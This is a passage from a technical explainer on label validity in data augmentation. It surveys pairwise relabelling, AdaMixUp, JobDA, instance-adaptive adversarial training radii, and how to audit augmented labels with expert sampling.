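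An ordinary classifier can miss this change because the word "great" is still there. Balashankar and colleagues therefore train a pairwise classifier $h$, which receives the original sentence $x$, its label $y$ and the edited sentence $x'$, and predicts the new label:

$$y' = h(x,\, x',\, y).$$

A fuller version of the pairwise classifier also receives the ordinary classifier's predictions for both sentences. The pairwise classifier only has to learn which edits change a label, so it needs few examples. People labelled 100 edited film-review sentences to train it, and it labelled about 900 more. The ordinary classifier then trained on all of these sentences.

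The table compares this with other ways of labelling the 900 sentences. The first column of results gives the error averaged over eight kinds of edit, and the second gives the error on Amazon reviews, which were not used in training.

| Labels for the other 900 sentences | Error on edited sentences | Error on Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No training on edited sentences | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Copied from the source, but reversed for negations | 7.3% | 21.5% |
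| Predicted by the ordinary classifier | 6.9% | 20.5% |
| None, only the 100 human labels used | 5.0% | – |
| Predicted by the full pairwise method | 1.9% | 12.9% |

Adding 900 sentences labelled by the ordinary classifier was worse than using the 100 human labels alone. As with filtering, the classifier's mistakes carry over into the data that should correct them. The pairwise classifier avoids much of this problem because it learns from people's judgements of altered examples.

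Part of the improvement came from the choice of sentences, since the full method also generates edits that the classifier is uncertain about. Without this step, the error on Amazon reviews was 17.2%, so better labels account for less than half of the gain on those reviews.

The pairwise classifier worked well even on kinds of edit it had not trained on. When it labelled negations for the ordinary classifier without having trained on them, the error on negations rose only from 2.2% to 2.5%. When neither classifier trained on negations, the error was 11.2%. Balashankar and colleagues did not check the quality of the predicted labels directly, and they tested only tasks with two classes.

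The same approach could work for sensor data, with a recorded window, an altered copy and the original label as inputs. But someone would first have to label some altered copies, which even experts find difficult. The approach seems most promising for signals such as heart recordings, where a specialist can judge at least some of the changes from the trace.

### AdaMixUp: learning which blends to avoid

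To avoid manifold intrusion (blends that match a real example but not its label), Guo and colleagues add two networks to ordinary mixup. For each pair of training examples, the policy region generator outputs two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\Delta$, and the software draws the blending weight at random between $\alpha$ and $\alpha+\Delta$. The intrusion discriminator estimates whether an input is a collected example or a blend. Training rewards the generator for blends that the discriminator recognises as blends, because those don't look like real examples.

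An equal blend of the handwritten 1 and 5 from earlier looks like a real 8, so the discriminator should classify it as real. The generator should then learn to choose a different range for that pair.

| Dataset | Error without mixing | Error with mixup | Error with AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.14% | 20.97% |
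| ImageNet, reduced image size | 53.00% | 54.89% | 49.17% |

Without the intrusion discriminator, AdaMixUp's error rose to 3.83% on CIFAR-10 and 24.75% on CIFAR-100, so learning the ranges isn't enough. However, mixup used its default setting throughout, while AdaMixUp adapted to each dataset, so a tuned mixup might have done better. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* reports that Manifold MixUp, which has no intrusion discriminator, performs at least as well as AdaMixUp.

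The learned ranges were very narrow, averaging 0.484 to 0.513 on CIFAR-10, so nearly all the blends were close to half and half. This makes sense, since an equal blend is the easiest to recognise as a double exposure. But the discriminator can use such visual traces to recognise a blend that a person would still read as an 8, so passing this test doesn't prove the soft label is right. AdaMixUp changes only which blends enter training and still labels them with mixup's straight-line proportions, which often don't match people's judgements.

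### JobDA: a separate label for each warp

JobDA expands the set of classes so that nobody has to decide whether a warped series still belongs to its old class. In *Joint-Label Learning by Dual Augmentation for Time Series Classification*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2021) cut each series into 2, 4 or 8 equal segments and alternately compress and stretch them. This gives four versions of each series, including the unaltered one. Each combination of class and version has its own label, so three classes become 12, such as "fall, unaltered" and "fall, two segments".

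When the trained network classifies a new series, the software adds up the four probabilities for each class. Suppose the network gives "sitting, unaltered" 35% and the other three sitting labels 5% in total, and gives "fall, unaltered" 25% and the three warped fall labels 20% in total. The answer is "fall", with 45% against 40%, although "sitting, unaltered" is the most probable single label.

If a warped fall resembles a real sit-down, JobDA lets the network learn to label the first as a warped fall and the second as an unaltered sit-down, without extending the class of unaltered falls to cover sit-downs. But this helps only if the network can detect the warping. If 100 warped falls are indistinguishable from 300 genuine sit-downs, the probabilities for "fall" still add up to 25%, as with ordinary labels.

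Ma, Zheng and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 85 UCR datasets. ResNet with JobDA had the best result, or tied for it, on 37 datasets, and its average rank was 2.65 (lower is better). ResNet trained on the same warped series with ordinary labels was best or tied on 17, with an average rank of 3.18. Without augmentation, ResNet was best or tied on 21, with an average rank of 3.05. The comparison between the first two is useful because they differ only in their labels. However, JobDA's advantage over the other ResNets was slight, and the tests used data with no added shift.

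Multiplying the labels can cause trouble when there are many similar classes. JobDA did worse on FacesUCR, which has 14 classes, each the head outline of a different person, and would need 56 labels. Amerehi and Healy (2024), in *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness*, avoid this for images by adding one entry to the label for each operation, instead of one for each combination of class and operation. With 100 classes and three operations, the label has 103 entries. A noisy photograph of a horse gets 5 to 10% for "noise" and the rest for "horse". They report that error fell by up to 23% on undisturbed photographs and 24% on corrupted ones, compared with the baseline. They assume that the operations preserve the class, so a copy that no longer looks like a horse still gets at least 90% for "horse".

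### A separate radius for each example

In adversarial training, a developer can correct the perturbation set instead of the label. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, point out that the usual radius for CIFAR-10 is too large for some photographs and needlessly small for others. For example, a change within this radius can turn one of the birds into something like a deer. This is consistent with the finding that perturbation sets around collected CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes don't overlap, because no such deer is in the training set.

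Researchers have proposed at least three ways to choose the radius $\varepsilon_i$ for example $i$:

- Instance-adaptive training starts with the same radius for everyone. In each later pass, it raises $\varepsilon_i$ by a small step if the attack fails even at the larger radius, and lowers it if the attack succeeds at the current one.
- Customised adversarial training, by Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *CAT*, starts at zero and raises $\varepsilon_i$ until an attack succeeds or the radius reaches a cap. It also softens the label in proportion to $\varepsilon_i$.
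- Maximum-margin training, by Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, estimates the distance from the example to the classifier's decision boundary and trains on the altered example at that point. It stops pushing once the distance exceeds a maximum.

The simple fall detector from earlier shows the effect. Its score is $2x_1 - 4x_2 - 3.6$, where $x_1$ is the highest acceleration in the window and $x_2$ the lowest, and a positive score means a fall. An attack with radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $6\varepsilon$, so the distance to the boundary is a sixth of the score. For the last row, we assume that the instance-adaptive method starts at 0.2 g, changes the radius in steps of 0.05 g, and leaves the detector unchanged.

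| | Weak fall | Strong fall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest acceleration | 3.2 g and 0.5 g | 4.0 g and 0.3 g |
| Score | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Maximum-margin radius | 0.13 g | 0.53 g |
| Final instance-adaptive radius | 0.10 g | 0.50 g |

As before, a radius of 0.2 g pushes the weak fall across the boundary. The adaptive method therefore lowers the radius to 0.15 g, where the score is still negative, and then to 0.10 g, where the score is positive. For the strong fall, the method increases the radius until the next step, 0.55 g, would change the classifier's answer.

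This boundary is the detector's and may differ from the true one. With a radius of 0.5 g, the strong fall can become a window with a peak of 3.5 g and a low of 0.8 g, which the detector still classifies as a fall. But under the simple rule that a fall dips below 0.8 g before it exceeds 1.4 g, this copy is not a fall, so its label is invalid. The radius can also be too small. If the detector is fragile near a valid example, the radius shrinks where the detector needs more training. Balaji and colleagues saw an extreme form of this at the start of training, when random predictions made all the radii shrink rapidly, so they begin with several passes at a fixed radius.

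The learned radii seem to partly reflect real ambiguity. Many photographs with a small radius looked ambiguous, and a change of 16 in 255 visibly altered their class. Those with a large radius stayed recognisable after the same change. On CIFAR-10, instance-adaptive training raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on undisturbed photographs from 83.2% to 87.3%, and on corrupted ones from 73.7% to 78.8%. Accuracy under a 1,000-step attack fell slightly, from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 95.5 to 85.2, but ordinary training without attacks did better still, at 76.7.

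Whether these methods improve robustness to attacks is less clear. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes larger and adaptive radii as ways to trade clean accuracy against robustness. Balaji and colleagues got a better trade-off with adaptive radii than with any fixed radius they tried. But *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that under AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, maximum-margin training produced models no more robust than standard adversarial training did.

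Cheng and colleagues report the largest gains. Customised training reached 73.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent and 61.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 52.7% and 50.7% for standard adversarial training. They note that softened labels tend to help more against projected gradient descent than against Carlini–Wagner, so some of the gain probably comes from misleading the attack's search. Neither the individual radii nor the softened labels helped much alone. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) applies the method to radio signals.

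### Auditing the labels

A modest audit can measure how many labels are invalid, which none of these methods does. The audit should begin before the main training run.

The first step is to compare how far each copy has moved with how far away the other classes are. For a copy $x'$ of the source $x$, calculate

$$\rho = \frac{d(x, x')}{\min_{j:\,y_j\neq y} d(x, x_j)},$$

where the denominator is the distance to the nearest collected example of another class. If $\rho$ is below one half in Euclidean distance, the copy is closer to its source than to any collected example of another class. (This guarantee doesn't hold for DTW.) A high value isn't proof of an invalid label, since a turned belt sensor moves a window about 20 g without changing its class. The ratio is useful mainly for deciding where to look. The developer can divide the copies into groups by transformation and by $\rho$, check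 more of them in the suspicious groups, and weight the results by the size of each group.

Next, an expert labels a random sample of altered copies, mixed in random order with unaltered recordings. The expert shouldn't see the original labels or know which recordings are altered. The possible answers should include "could be several classes" and "none of these". Taking only one copy from each source keeps the judgements independent. Where software can measure the class, as with heart rate, it can replace the expert.

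The expert's rejection rate on unaltered recordings measures how often they disagree with labels for reasons other than augmentation. If the expert rejects 15% of the labels on augmented copies and 10% on originals, augmentation accounts for only about 5 percentage points.

### How many copies to relabel

If a share $p$ of the labels is invalid and the expert is reliable, the number of copies needed for a 95% margin of error of $\pm E$ is approximately

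$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

| Share of invalid labels | Margin of error | Copies to relabel |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±5 points | 246 |
| 10% | ±3 points | 385 |
| 5% | ±2 points | 457 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,825 |

A sample of 100 copies is enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to measure a minor one. If the expert finds five invalid labels in 100, the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. If the expert finds none, it could still be 3%. To show that the share is below 1%, the expert has to check about 300 copies and find no invalid labels. Each class or transformation for which the developer wants an estimate needs its own sample of this size.

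An audit needs many more recordings when the expert is unreliable. If the expert's disagreement rate is 15% on copies and 10% on originals, the developer needs about 2,100 of each to estimate the difference to within 2 points. Fewer are enough if the expert sees both versions of the same recordings and tends to make errors on both versions together. For difficult sensor traces, the developer may do better to settle for a rough estimate and remove the transformations that look worst.

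The developer can test a filter the same way, by having the expert label some of the discarded copies and some of the kept ones. If most of the discarded copies have valid labels, the filter is removing difficult examples that the network could have learned from.

Finally, the developer trains the classifier several times with and without augmentation and compares the accuracy for each class, on both shifted and ordinary test data. The comparison should also show which wrong answers became more common, since invalid labels on scaled falls may lower accuracy on sit-downs rather than on falls. Small classes need caution too, because with 100 test windows and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If accuracy drops for a class, the developer can correct or remove the suspect copies, or use milder settings for the class they came from, and train again. An improvement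 would be much stronger evidence of invalid labels than the original drop.
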